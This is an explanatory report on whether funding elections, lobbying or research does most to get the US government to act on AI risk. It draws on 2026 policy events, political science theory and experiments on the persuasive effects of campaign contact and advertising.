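# Is electoral politics a high-leverage route to government action on AI risk, compared with lobbying and research?

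## The three routes and what government can do about AI risk

Governments can require AI developers to take precautions, pay for work that makes AI systems safer, and prosecute people who use those systems to do harm. The risks range from AI-assisted cyberattacks to people losing control of AI systems, and many people who worry about them want governments to do much more. Someone who wants this and has $100,000 or a year of work to give has to choose where to put it. The money could buy advertising in a close election, pay a lobbyist to meet the staff of sitting legislators, or pay a researcher to work out, say, how an official could tell that a new model is dangerous. Which of these gets the most government action for the same money or work, and when?

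The electoral route means trying to change who holds office, or what officeholders fear at the next election, through votes, donations, campaign work or advertising. Lobbying means trying to persuade current officeholders or their staff, directly or by mobilising constituents. The research route means producing technical or policy work that officials use when they make decisions, draft rules or enforce them.

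The three routes overlap. In July 2026 Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, announced a $15 million project to build support for them among Republicans and conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The project is lobbying if those conservatives call their senators about a bill, but it becomes electoral if a senator starts to worry about the next primary.

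### Leverage and the next dollar

Leverage is the expected change in government action, weighted by how much that action matters, per extra dollar or hour spent. If an extra sum *c* raises the probability of a government action by Δ*p*, and the donor values that action at *V*, the leverage is Δ*p* × *V* / *c*, added up over all the actions the money might affect, with harmful actions given a negative *V*. Much of the disagreement about the three routes is about *V*. For example, a donor who thinks disclosure rules do little and mandatory testing does a lot will accept a far smaller chance of getting mandatory testing than of getting disclosure rules.

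The marginal effect of money (what the next dollar adds) can differ greatly from the average effect of everything spent so far. In an invented example, a lobbying campaign has spent $10 million and raised a bill's chance of passing by 20 percentage points, while a research project on the same subject has spent $2 million and raised it by 2 points. On average, lobbying has added 2 points per million dollars and research 1. But the lobbyists have already met every office that will see them, so their next million would add only half a point. The researchers' next million would add 1.5 points, because it would let them finish a test that doubtful committee staff keep asking about. A donor who chose lobbying for its higher average effect would get a third of what the same money would have achieved in research.

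Something like this happened in the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, the largest of the AI industry's election groups, finished with more than $20 million unspent, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). One more dollar given to the group in October probably achieved nothing before the vote, whatever its average dollar achieved.

Donors also have to consider what would have happened without their donation. If another funder would have paid for the test anyway, the donation mostly frees that funder's money for something else.

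### Regulation, funding and enforcement

Regulation means binding rules. For example, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026).

The federal government has stopped well short of that. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give agencies access to certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. Developers may decline, and the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance. The administration finalised the voluntary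 framework around the start of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

Whether an instruction leads to new staff and equipment depends on funding. In the same order, Trump told the Treasury and other agencies to form a clearinghouse that would find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. But a president cannot appropriate money, and the order applies only "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically asked for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. Government can also influence developers through what it buys. Three days after the order, Trump issued a memorandum that tells national security agencies to make sure the AI systems they adopt are reliable and controllable, which gives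 developers who want those contracts a reason to meet that standard.

Enforcement means using legal authority against particular people and companies. Executive Order 14409 makes it a priority for the Attorney General to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers, under existing fraud and hacking laws. The administration also required Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to the Congressional Research Service. That decision constrained a developer more than anything in the voluntary framework does. Enforcement can also be used against AI rules. The Justice Department intervened to support xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in its lawsuit against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

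### Who holds these powers

Congress has the most power, since only it can pass federal statutes and appropriate federal money. All three routes reach it, because voters choose the whole House and about a third of the Senate every two years, lobbyists can see members and staff at any time, and committees hear from experts. But many people have to agree before a bill becomes law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 senators in practice, and then either the president's signature or two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. One more sympathetic member rarely changes whether a bill passes. The case for electing one rests largely on the hope of a champion, a legislator who makes AI risk a personal priority and uses political capital on it.

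The president can act faster, but the results are easier to undo. President Biden's main AI order, signed in October 2023, covered some of the same tasks as Executive Order 14409. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so one election undid the result of whatever lobbying and research had gone into it. The next presidential election is in November 2028. Until then, only lobbying and research can influence the president directly, and Trump has shown that he prefers agreements without new regulation. On 29 September 2026, he and executives of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed an accord on internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for frontier models. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and Trump called it morally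 binding. The executive order he signed that day concerned terminology, replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

Elections affect the officials who run federal agencies only indirectly, through the president who appoints agency heads, the Senate that confirms many of them, and the Congress that sets agency budgets. Research can reach agencies more directly. Executive Order 14409 leaves it to the director of the National Security Agency to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The agency therefore needs a sound way to measure hacking ability, which outside researchers could offer. However, the benchmarking is classified, so they may never learn whether the agency used their work.

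State governments can regulate AI and enforce the law, and elections affect both. New York and California have passed laws on frontier models. Most states also elect their attorney general, who brings cases on the state's behalf. Democrats flipped five of these offices in November 2026 and are set to hold a majority of them, according to Law360's *State AG Race Wins Set To Give Dems Control Of Most Offices*. Congress could take away much of this power through preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year preemption in a draft bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

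Conclusions that depend on this American division of powers do not easily apply to other countries. In Britain, the party that wins a parliamentary majority normally controls both legislation and the ministries, so one election can change more of the government at once. British law also caps campaign spending, so donors can fund much less campaigning.

### What the law lets each kind of money do

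US law treats political money differently according to who holds it. Four vehicles matter most here, including two kinds of nonprofit named after sections of the tax code.

| Vehicle | Election work | Lobbying | Gifts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | None for or against any candidate | Within limits | No cap; tax-deductible |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Some, but not as its main activity | No limit | No cap; not deductible as charity; donors usually private |
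| Candidate committee | Runs the candidate's own campaign | Not its function | $3,500 per person per election in 2025–26; larger donors public |
| Super PAC | Unlimited spending, but no gifts to candidates and no coordinating advertising with them | Not its function | No cap; larger donors public |

The contribution limit applies separately to the primary and the general election, so the donor with $100,000 could give a favoured candidate for Congress at most $7,000 in total. The rest could go to other candidates, or to a super PAC whose advertising the candidate does not control. Companies may not give to federal candidates, but they may give to super PACs. Unpaid work does not count as a contribution, so a donor who has reached the limit can still knock on doors.

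Money already given to a charity mostly cannot be used for elections or lobbying. A foundation cannot spend its endowment on a congressional race, and private foundations may not earmark grants for lobbying. Public charities that choose a fixed spending test may spend at most $1 million a year on lobbying, whatever their size. The choice between funding elections and funding research is therefore open mainly to companies and to individuals who have not yet given their money away. Foreigners without permanent US residence can fund American research but may not donate to American campaigns.

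Tax deductions favor research over electoral politics, even for donors who can fund either. A donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar can give about $154 to a charity for the same after-tax cost as giving $100 to a super PAC. Research at a charity could therefore be about a third less effective per dollar received and still achieve as much for the same after-tax cost.

Money moves more easily from advocacy groups into elections. In the second quarter of 2026, Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), gave nearly $10 million to an affiliated super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. The super PAC has to name Public First Action as the source, but Public First Action does not have to name its own donors.

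### The main organisations

Leading the Future is a super PAC that wants rapid AI development, light regulation and one national standard instead of differing state laws. According to Gage, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm a16z, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. It works through Think Big, which backs Democrats, and American Mission, which backs Republicans. By spring 2026 it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*.

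Public First is the main network on the other side. It consists of a nonprofit, Public First Action, and three super PACs: Public First PAC, Jobs and Democracy (which supports Democrats), and Defending Our Values (which supports Republicans). Anthropic has given the nonprofit $40 million, Gage reports, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First PAC $1 million. Anthropic competes with OpenAI for customers and staff, so the contest between the two networks is partly commercial. Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, try to defeat candidates they see as friendly to the AI industry. Guardrails Alliance gets its money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors.

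Several groups lobby for AI safety. Brad Carson, a former congressman and one of Public First's leaders, has also headed Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) in Washington. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying arm of a San Francisco research charity. Encode began as a student organisation and has sponsored AI bills in California. ControlAI, which started in London, briefs legislators one at a time on the risk of human extinction. The Future of Life Institute, known for its 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI training, gets most of its funding from a cryptocurrency gift that the programmer Vitalik Buterin made in 2021.

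AI developers and a few of their leaders and investors put more than $180 million into election groups ahead of the 2026 midterms, including Anthropic's donations, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent Alphabet together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, WYSU reported, though Meta and Alphabet also lobby Congress on many issues besides AI. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying and OpenAI spent $1.02 million.

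### The position in December 2026

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November, according to WilmerHale's *2026 US Midterm Elections and the Impact on Philanthropy and Nonprofits* (2026), and take control in January 2027. Trump, a Republican, remains president until January 2029. Congress has passed no statute on the safety of frontier AI. In late September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). The main AI safety statutes are therefore state laws, which industry lobbying weakened before they passed. Many members of the new Congress want stricter rules, but Trump favours a light touch and can veto their bills, as Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*. Congress can still investigate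 AI companies without his approval. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises these companies to check how they keep documents and to expect inquiries from early in the new session.

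## What theories of politics predict about each route

Elections can change policy through selection, when a new person takes office and makes different decisions, or through incentive, when the incumbent makes different decisions for fear of losing. *Electoral Accountability and the Control of Politicians* (Fearon, 2012) describes these as selecting good types and sanctioning poor performance. A donor who helps elect a candidate already worried about AI is using selection. A super PAC that promises to attack anyone who votes for preemption is using incentive, which can work even if no seat changes hands.

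Selecting candidates who already share a donor's aims should matter more when it is hard to write promises that cover future decisions. In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge (2008) argues that selection works well when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and must act flexibly. AI policy seems to fit these conditions. A senator elected in November 2026 will serve until January 2033 and vote on AI systems that nobody has built yet, so a pledge to support a particular bill may soon be out of date. It is unclear whether donors can tell before an election which candidates really share their aims.

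Choosing the better candidate can also conflict with punishing a broken promise. Suppose a senator breaks a promise on AI, but the challenger would be worse. Voters who look ahead will keep the senator, who knows this and so has little reason to fear removal. A group that spends in dozens of races has less of this problem, because it can help a worse challenger once if that makes other members of Congress take its threats seriously.

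### When candidates follow the median voter

The best-known theory of politicians' incentives comes from the economist Anthony Downs, who in 1957 treated parties as teams trying to win votes. In an example with two candidates and 101 voters ranked by how strictly they want the government to regulate AI, each voter chooses the candidate whose position is nearest. A candidate who adopts the view of the 51st voter, the median, beats an opponent who holds any other view, because the median voter and all 50 voters on the side away from the opponent are closer to the first candidate. Both candidates therefore end up adopting the median voter's view.

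If the median voter theorem fully described politics, donors would waste their money by backing one candidate over another, since both would do the same in office. Donors would do better to change the median voter's mind, which would shift both candidates' positions.

Downs's result holds only if voters know the candidates' positions on AI and vote accordingly. If most voters decide on prices or immigration, candidates can take almost any position on AI they like, and then who they are and who has talked to them matter a great deal. The result also assumes that positions fall along a single line. When voters care about two or more separate issues, usually no position beats every other in a majority vote, and the outcome depends heavily on who decides which options come up and in what order. In a safe seat, the median voter in the dominant party's primary may matter more than the median voter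 in the district. Candidates also have convictions, and nothing forces them to keep their promises once they win.

Later models drop the assumption that politicians know how everyone will vote. In these models, politicians favour groups with many members who might switch sides. 50,000 people who would change their vote over AI could then matter more to politicians than 500,000 who tell pollsters they want regulation but vote on other issues. Only surveys and election results can show whether a group of such swing voters exists.

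### Why one more friendly vote rarely changes a law

Most federal laws need more than the median legislator's support to pass. Krehbiel argues in *Pivotal Politics* that the decisive vote is the one needed to end a filibuster or override a veto. A filibuster lets 41 of the 100 senators block most bills by refusing to end debate.

*Revolving Gridlock*, a book on US policymaking from Carter to Clinton, builds on this idea. Senators can be ranked from the one who wants the strictest rules to the one who wants the loosest. If the president wants loose rules, Congress cannot change any policy that lies between the positions of the 41st and 67th senators. The 41 strictest senators would filibuster any loosening, and the 34 loosest would uphold a veto of any tightening.

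In 1989, for example, the minimum wage was outside that range, at $3.35 an hour. The book estimates that the legislator whose vote would decide a veto override preferred $4.00. That legislator would accept anything up to $4.65, which is as far above $4.00 as $3.35 is below it. Some increase was therefore likely, but its size depended on bargaining. President George H. W. Bush vetoed a rise to $4.55 and later signed one to $4.25.

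Congress left the federal minimum wage at $3.35 for most of the 1980s while inflation reduced its value, until a large majority thought it too low. AI policy could drift in the same way. If Congress does nothing while models become more capable, having no federal law on frontier AI becomes a more extreme policy every year. The gridlock could eventually end without any change in who holds office. The policy change might also be large, since a more extreme starting point allows a bigger shift, as Magazinnik notes in *Introduction to the American Political Process*.

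The House has no filibuster, so with every member voting, a bill needs 218 of 435 votes to pass, or 290 to override a veto. If a donor helps elect a strong supporter of mandatory testing for frontier models, the bill gains a vote only if the new member replaces an opponent. That vote changes the result only if supporters were exactly one short. The bill still has to get through the Senate and past the president.

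The new member may also matter by doing the work a bill needs, such as writing it, finding co-sponsors and pushing for a hearing, though a committee chair can do far more of this than a newcomer. Very occasionally, one seat also decides which party controls the House, and so who chairs its committees.

A Senate majority is worth much more than one House seat, but it is not enough to pass new laws if the president opposes them. If Trump vetoes an AI bill that has the support of exactly 60 senators and 218 representatives in the new Congress, its supporters need seven more senators and 72 more representatives to override him. They would need none of those extra votes if he signed it. Under the model, lobbying the president or writing a bill he would sign is therefore better than paying for a few more seats, unless he is nearly impossible to persuade. A bill would still need 60 senators under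 a friendly president, so *Institutional and Partisan Sources of Gridlock* (Krehbiel 1996) predicts gridlock even when one party controls the presidency and both chambers.

The majority can still hold hearings, issue subpoenas and refuse to confirm nominees. Blocking a bill is also much easier than passing one. Forty-one senators can stop a preemption law, unless its supporters put it in a budget bill that is exempt from the filibuster or attach it to a must-pass bill.

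Earlier tests found little support for the theory's implication that Congress passes fewer major laws when the blocked range is wider, but *Pivotal Politics and the ideological content of Landmark Laws* (2017) reports better support after separating laws that involve ideology from those that do not. The theory may fit AI poorly because the issue does not yet divide Congress neatly. For example, a Republican and a Democrat wrote the three-year preemption draft together. Magazinnik points out that Krehbiel also leaves out parties and interest groups. Party leaders can keep a popular bill from reaching a vote, and a minority may block a bill it likes in order to deny the other party a success.

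### Lobbying as help for people who already agree

Lobbyists spend most of their time with their firmest allies, which is strange if their job is to change minds or buy votes. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains this by treating lobbying as free help. Legislators care about many issues but have too little staff time for most of them. Lobbyists specialise, so they can supply allies with policy analysis, draft amendments and news of how other members plan to vote.

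Some of this help ends up going to other issues. Suppose an office gives AI a tenth of its time, and a lobbyist saves it ten hours by writing a speech. If the office divides its time as before, it spends only one extra hour on AI. A champion's office that gives AI half its time would spend five. Lobbyists can reduce this loss by offering help that the office can use only if it adds its own effort, such as an idea for an amendment that a staff member has to develop with them. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant. They expect lobbyists to favour strong allies, especially those who get a lot done, such as committee leaders.

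Groups do not need election money to lobby in this way. Congressional offices often seek the expertise of think tanks and public interest groups that have no donations to offer and few members to mobilise. Much of what these groups supply is research. A researcher might work out how to test a model for hacking ability, and a lobbyist might then help an ally turn the test into an amendment, so it would be hard to credit only one of them with the result.

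Hiring more lobbyists would achieve little when few legislators agree with them, because three allies can use only so much help and an uncommitted office may spend the time it saves on something else. Electing one more ally would give the existing lobbyists another legislator to work with. If there were already thirty allies, all short of staff, an extra lobbyist would probably do more than an extra ally.

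Lobbyists could also try to persuade legislators to become allies. Hall and Deardorff think this makes sense mainly when a legislator has only a weak preference, a public vote is likely and its outcome is in doubt. Many members have never had to take a firm position on AI risk, so the first condition is common, but the other two are not. ControlAI gives private briefings in the hope that members will change their minds long before a vote. If it is right, the theory underrates persuasion on new issues.

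Mobilising constituents can work on more kinds of legislator. When enough voters call about an issue, an ally should work harder on it, an opponent may fight less hard without changing sides, and someone in the middle may switch. Studies that count only changed votes would miss the first two effects. But an ally's extra work may not lead to government action, and the theory doesn't predict how often it will.

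### Why so little money goes into politics

If money buys policy, people spend surprisingly little on it. The economist Gordon Tullock raised this puzzle in 1972, when US campaigns cost about $200 million and government decisions affected hundreds of billions. *Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found a similar gap in the 2000 elections. Campaigns, parties and other groups raised about $3 billion, while the federal government spent $2 trillion. Defence firms and people connected with them gave $13.2 million in a year when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

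Companies would give candidates all they legally could if contributions earned the absurdly high returns that some estimates imply, but most contributions were well below the limit. One estimate is that $192,000 from the sugar industry in 1985 saved a subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years, or about $26,000 for every dollar given. Companies gave through political action committees (PACs), which collect voluntary donations and pass them to candidates within legal limits. Only 4 per cent of PAC contributions to congressional candidates came close to the limit, and 40 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had no PAC.

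Ansolabehere and colleagues answer that most donors give for much the same reasons as people give to charity, not as an investment. They believe in the cause, enjoy taking part or have a friend who asked. Individuals provided about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion, in gifts that averaged about $115. Politicians who can raise money from millions of such people have little need to sell their votes to one industry.

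The evidence on votes supports this. In the nearly 40 papers that Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed, about three in four estimates showed either no significant effect of contributions or an effect in the wrong direction. They also studied House members' scores, out of 100, for how often they voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, between 1978 and 1994. In one comparison, another $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points. The effect vanished when they compared each member's scores over time. A change in the party holding the seat moved the score by more than 30 points, which is hard to reconcile with Downs's model, in which the two candidates should have voted alike.

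One reason interest groups do not spend billions on electing friendly candidates is that an extra $100,000 probably changed the vote in a typical House race by no more than one percentage point. Another is that a company that helps elect a friendly member shares the benefit with its competitors, so each company has a reason to let the others pay. Many groups seem to prefer access to sitting officials. In 1997 and 1998, interest groups spent about $3 billion on lobbying, ten times what they gave through PACs.

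The problem of shared benefits should make donors who worry about AI risk more hopeful about political spending. Safer AI would benefit almost everyone, so each donor would get only a tiny part of the gain. Political spending could therefore do the public a lot of good even if it were a bad investment for any company, and a lack of such spending is only weak evidence that it achieves little.

The figures also predate the 2010 court decisions that opened the way for super PACs. The AI developers and investors who funded election groups in 2026 seem unlike donors who give $115 because a friend asked. A large reserve of campaign money may also frighten members of Congress before anyone spends it, and studies of contributions and votes would miss that effect.

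### Short windows for action

A campaign may wait years for a chance to change the law. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon described three partly independent streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists develop, and politics, including whether officials want to act. Occasionally the streams meet and create an opportunity, which DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe as often fleeting. If nobody uses it, attention moves to something else.

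An election or a serious AI-assisted attack on hospitals might open such a window. Officials might then want a proposal within weeks, which is too little time to design a reliable test for dangerous models, so someone has to design one in advance.

The value of research therefore depends partly on timing. Suppose a policy window has a 20 per cent chance of opening in any year. If a proposal stays usable for three years, the chance that a window opens in that time is about 49 per cent. If AI changes so quickly that the proposal lasts only a year, the chance falls to 20 per cent unless researchers update it.

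Supporters of rival proposals can use the same policy window. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes getting an issue onto the agenda from the later step, when officials choose among competing ideas. Public alarm about AI could lead to mandatory testing, or to a weak disclosure law that overrides stronger state rules, if that is the bill with a finished text and enough votes.

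After almost any law passes, one can find the problem, proposal and political will that Kingdon describes, but it is much harder to forecast when the next policy window will open. Case histories are also needed to show whether officials use work that specialists prepared in advance.

### Multiplying the three chances

A simple product brings these ideas together:

**Chance of action = chance of a willing majority × chance of a ready proposal × chance of competent enforcement**

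*M* is the chance of a willing majority, meaning enough votes to get past every obstacle, including a veto. *R* is the chance that a good proposal is ready if that majority exists, and *E* is the chance that an agency enforces the law well if it passes. A small increase in *M* raises the chance of action by that increase times *R* × *E*. Extra votes therefore add little to the chance of action if there is no good bill to vote for or nobody able to enforce it.

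In the invented example below, $1 million adds five percentage points to any one of the three. The last three columns give the resulting rise in the chance of action, in percentage points.

| Situation | *M* | *R* | *E* | Chance of action | Spend on *M* | Spend on *R* | Spend on *E* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few supporters in office | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% | **0.75** | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| An election brings in supporters | 60% | 30% | 50% | 9% | 0.75 | **1.5** | 0.9 |
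| Researchers finish the proposal | 60% | 80% | 50% | 24% | 2.0 | 1.5 | **2.4** |

At first, the money is best spent on winning votes, through elections or lobbying. After the election, work on the proposal is worth twice as much as before, while raising *M* by another five points is worth the same. Once the proposal is ready, the money is best spent on enforcement, for example by training people who can test models or lobbying Congress for the agency's budget.

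In each situation, the best investment is the one that raises the lowest figure, but only because a point of any figure costs the same. If $1 million bought only one point of *M* in the first situation, it would add 0.15 points to the chance of action, while spending it on research would add 0.25. Research would then be the better choice, even though votes would still be scarcest.

The three chances also affect one another. Research may raise *M* as well as *R*, because a vague proposal can lose votes and a convincing demonstration of danger can win them. Stricter bills will often have a lower *M*, which donors have to weigh against how much more those bills would achieve. For an executive order, *M* is the chance that the president is willing. The prices are the hardest numbers to find, since none of these theories includes a figure for how many points $1 million buys when spent on a close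 election, a lobbying campaign or a research group.

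## Experiments on whether campaign money changes who wins

Researchers have estimated how much it costs to win one more vote, which is one part of the price of a close election. They can't get this figure by comparing what winners and losers spent. Maxwell (2022) argues in *Money's Not Enough* that donations often reflect how attractive a candidate already is to voters. The higher-spending candidate won 87.71 per cent of US House races in 2020, but many of those races were in safe seats, where the winner hardly needed the money.

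Among incumbents, the comparison can mislead in the opposite direction, making spending appear to lose votes. An incumbent who expects 70 per cent of the vote has little reason to raise money, while one with a strong challenger may raise five times as much and win with 51 per cent.

An experiment avoids both problems. Researchers randomly choose which voters receive a leaflet, a visit or an advert, so those voters differ from the others only by chance. If the difference in how the two groups vote is larger than chance would explain, the campaign caused it.

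### Leaflets, phone calls and conversations

*The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 earlier field experiments with nine new studies. In the earlier experiments, contact during the last two months of a general election campaign won over about one voter in 800. Kalla and Broockman thought the evidence could support an estimate of one in 175 at most.

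Their own studies tested door-to-door conversations, which should persuade better than leaflets, with Working America, a group that canvasses working-class voters. The group first enrolled voters in an online survey on many subjects, so that they would not connect it with a later visit. Canvassers then gave some voters a pitch for a candidate and others an unrelated message, and the group resurveyed everyone who had come to the door. In the experiments that measured opinion in the last two months of the 2016 campaign, the average effect was about a quarter of a point against the candidate being promoted, with a margin of error of about two points.

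The same canvassing group showed it could persuade voters in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic primary for mayor, which had no incumbent. A week after the visits, it had raised support for its candidate by about 11 percentage points. The estimated effect was still 9 points in the last week of the campaign, but by then it was too imprecise to rule out chance.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that party labels settle most people's choice in a general election, and that by November voters have already heard whatever they care to remember about the candidates. In a primary all the candidates belong to the same party, so a conversation can have a larger effect. The same should be true of ballot measures, where the average effect was 3.2 points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 5.0).

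The evidence on primaries is weaker than this theory implies. The average effect across only seven estimates from earlier experiments was 4.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, so the data do not rule out an average of zero. The most precise estimate, for leaflets sent by post, was 1.4 points.

Early contact also seems to work in general elections at first, but the effect fades. Television adverts for Rick Perry, the governor of Texas, raised support by about 5 points many months before the 2006 election, and the gain disappeared within a week. In Ohio's 2016 Senate race, canvassing in late August raised support by about 6 points, but the effect was gone by election day. Repeating the visits in the autumn had no effect, even at first. A group that tests an AI message in June and finds that it moves voters should therefore expect few of those votes in November. These studies did not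 test whether early persuasion fades as quickly in primaries.

A more lasting exception came from Oregon's 2008 Senate race, where an abortion-rights group surveyed voters and sent leaflets to those who agreed with it. The leaflets described the Republican senator's record, which many of these voters had misunderstood, and changed about 4 votes per 100. A group could try the same with voters who want strict AI rules and whose usual party has nominated someone who opposes them. But those voters would have to care enough about AI to abandon their party, and most people do not answer the surveys a group would need to find them.

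Working America also used early experiments to find out which voters its canvassers could persuade. *What Campaigns Need to Know* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) reports that this gained the group 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than ordinary targeting in one state in the 2016 presidential race. Kalla and Broockman are more cautious in their longer paper, because the group did not choose at random whom to visit in this later stage and the result could be due to chance.

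Campaigns can also use the same visits to get existing supporters to vote. In North Carolina in 2016, a visit from Working America raised turnout by nearly 2 points. Kalla and Broockman think its canvassers would have gained fewer votes by trying to change people's minds instead.

The cost of a vote depends heavily on which of these results applies. Suppose each completed conversation costs $20. Across all the studies of personal contact late in general elections, 100 conversations gained 0.58 votes on average, or about $3,400 a vote. At the top of the confidence interval, 1.66 votes, the cost would be about $1,200 a vote. The bottom is below zero, so the money might buy no votes. At the Philadelphia rate of 11 votes per 100 conversations, a vote would cost about $180.

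None of these experiments tested a message about AI policy, and they all predate chatbots that can hold a long conversation with a voter. If a chatbot could persuade primary voters as well as Working America's canvassers did, for a few cents per voter, it would make winning votes far cheaper, at least until rival campaigns used one too.

### What one advert does

*The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* reports 59 experiments in which Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 adverts from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. Each week for 29 weeks, they showed some people campaign adverts and others a car insurance advert, then asked about the candidates. A campaign advert moved opinion of its target by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

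Coppock and colleagues found little sign that these averages hide a few very effective adverts and many useless ones. Attack adverts did about as well as positive ones, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded about equally. Adverts shown during the primaries did no better than later ones, which seems to conflict with Kalla and Broockman's view of primaries. But most viewers already had opinions about Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton, whereas few would have any about a state legislator running for Congress.

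The experiments probably overstate the effect of seeing an advert once, since people had to watch it and answered questions immediately afterwards. But real campaigns show their adverts many times, and small effects may add up. Coppock said in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that the effects "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election".

Online adverts have not done better in actual elections. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised where digital adverts appeared, with more than 1.1 million impressions, and found little effect on the Democratic share of the vote in each precinct. Testing can help a campaign choose among adverts, because even professionals find it hard to guess which ones will persuade. But Hewitt et al. (2024) conclude that the benefit goes mainly to campaigns rich enough to show the best advert widely. Testing would therefore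 help a large super PAC more than a candidate with a small budget.

### Television markets as an accidental experiment

Few candidates will switch off their advertising to help researchers, as The New Republic's *Do Political Ads Even Work?* notes. Researchers can instead compare votes in neighbouring counties of the same state that belong to different television markets but are otherwise much alike. Each US county belongs to one market and receives its local stations, and campaigns buy adverts for a whole market at a time. In 2008, for example, people in the Illinois part of the St Louis market saw more presidential adverts than other people in Illinois, partly because the same stations reached Missouri, where the race was close.

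*Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) examines the effect of political advertising in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. Where the average person saw about 22 more adverts for one candidate than for the other, that candidate's margin rose by about half a percentage point. Total turnout hardly changed.

Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, extended the method to more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018. They estimated how much a candidate's vote share rises when stations in a market show 100 more adverts for that candidate than for the opponent in the last two months of the race. The table gives their results from neighbouring counties and the cost per vote for the three offices where they calculated it.

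| Office | Gain from 100 more adverts (percentage points) | Cost per vote | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 0.018 | $365 | $240–$800 |
| Senate | 0.038 | $200 | $150–$310 |
| Governor | 0.055 | $125 | $90–$190 |
| House | 0.084 | – | – |
| State attorney general | 0.192 | – | – |
| State treasurer | 0.352 | – | – |

The ranges follow from the standard errors that Sides and colleagues report. For the Senate, the standard error is 0.007, so the true gain probably lies between 0.0243 and 0.0517 points. At 0.0517 points, a vote costs $200 × 0.038 ÷ 0.0517, or about $147. At 0.0243 points, it costs about $313. The uncertainty is wider than this range because advert prices also vary.

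Spenkuch and Toniatti reached a lower figure for presidential races by a different calculation:

1. In the last 60 days of the 2008 campaign, the average adult saw about 45 adverts for Barack Obama and 30 for John McCain.
2. Obama's adverts changed the behaviour of about 1.1 per cent of the people who would not otherwise have voted for him, and McCain's about 0.4 per cent.
3. With 206 million eligible voters, this comes to about 2.2 million votes.
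4. The two campaigns spent $366 million on television, and $366 million ÷ 2.2 million is about $170 a vote.

The standard errors on the two percentages imply a range of roughly $130 to $240, if the errors are independent. Much of this spending cancelled out. Cutting Obama's adverts to McCain's level would have changed the gap between them by only a little over half a million votes.

These prices are for an advantage over the other side, so they hold only if the opponent's supporters do not respond with more advertising. Sides and colleagues found that opponents usually match each other's advertising. They saw little sign of diminishing returns until advertising reached very high levels. Timing mattered more, since adverts won votes in September and October but not in the summer.

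Spenkuch and Toniatti think television adverts affect elections mainly by changing which party's supporters turn out. Sides and colleagues find no such effect when they compare neighbouring counties, and they argue that adverts persuade people who know little about the candidates. In their survey data, 47 per cent of respondents could not say how liberal or conservative the House candidates were, compared with 15 per cent for presidential candidates.

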